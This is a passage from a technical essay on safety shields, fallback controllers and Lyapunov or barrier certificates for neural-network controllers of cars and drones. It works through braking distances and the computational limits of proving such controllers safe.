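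The fallback has to be safe from every state in which it might take over. For the two cars, this follows from a line of algebra. A drone cannot simply stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to keep it flying and may need its own Lyapunov or barrier proof.

The proof also holds only for the plant model it assumes. The shield above assumes that the brakes act immediately, but in the ARCH plant the acceleration lags by about half a second. With this lag, a car closing at 20 metres per second needs about 49 metres to stop closing, even if the controller commands full braking at once. In the example, the shield accepted a command to accelerate at a gap of 45 metres, when the lag would already have made a collision unavoidable.

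### The cost in performance

A check has to allow for the worst conditions it covers. If a wet road reduces the strongest braking from 5 to 3 metres per second squared, the distance needed at a closing speed of 20 metres per second rises from 40 to 67 metres. A shield that can't detect whether the road is wet has to use the larger figure, so it will often intervene unnecessarily on a dry road.

Sudden full braking is also uncomfortable and can endanger the car behind. A gentler shield could accept any command that meets the barrier condition and otherwise choose the closest one that does. For the two cars, the braking rate must then be at least

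b(1 − αh/v)

With v = 20 and h = 10, α = 0.5 per second requires braking at 3.75 metres per second squared, and α = 1 requires 2.5. The smaller α makes the shield start braking at a gap of 80 metres instead of 60. The designer can choose early, gentle interventions or later, sharper ones, but both restrict the network.

The total loss depends on how often the shield intervenes. A network trained without a shield may perform poorly after an override because the override can lead to states that its training didn't cover. Training with the shield on should reduce this problem, but the network may become dependent on the shield.

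### Objections and replies

Researchers have proved learned certificates mostly for systems with few state variables. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the computation needed for branch and bound grows rapidly with the number of variables and can make verification infeasible. The two-stage study provides simulations but no proof for a drone with 12 state variables.

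Better training has already cut the time some proofs take from hours to under a minute, and many useful controllers have no more than eight state variables. For larger systems, it may be more practical to prove properties over a limited period of operation. CORA's proof for the 12-variable quadrotor in ARCH-COMP is an example, but it covers a single manoeuvre from a limited set of starting states, so it is much weaker than a proof of stability.

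Another objection is that a failed search for a certificate does not show that the controller is unsafe. A counterexample may only be a state where this V rises, and another V might work. For the 12-variable drone, more than a million simulated flights from the estimated region reached the target, but a search still often found states that violated the Lyapunov condition. Even a successful proof can cover only part of the region where a controller works. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a controller keeps an iron ball floating in a magnetic field, and its region of attraction appears larger than the proof guarantees.

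A failed search therefore means "unknown", not "violated". It is still more useful than an "unknown" about a finished controller, because the designer can change both the controller and V, and the counterexamples show where. Simulating the loop from the counterexample states can help show whether the controller or the certificate is at fault.

A runtime check moves the burden of proof from the network to the check, the fallback and the plant model. That burden may be much smaller, because a closed-loop proof about the network needs a plant model anyway, and engineers can design the check and the fallback to be easy to verify. The benefit is greatest when a simple action such as braking is enough to keep the system safe. If the fallback has to perform a difficult manoeuvre, proving it safe may be as hard as proving the network safe.
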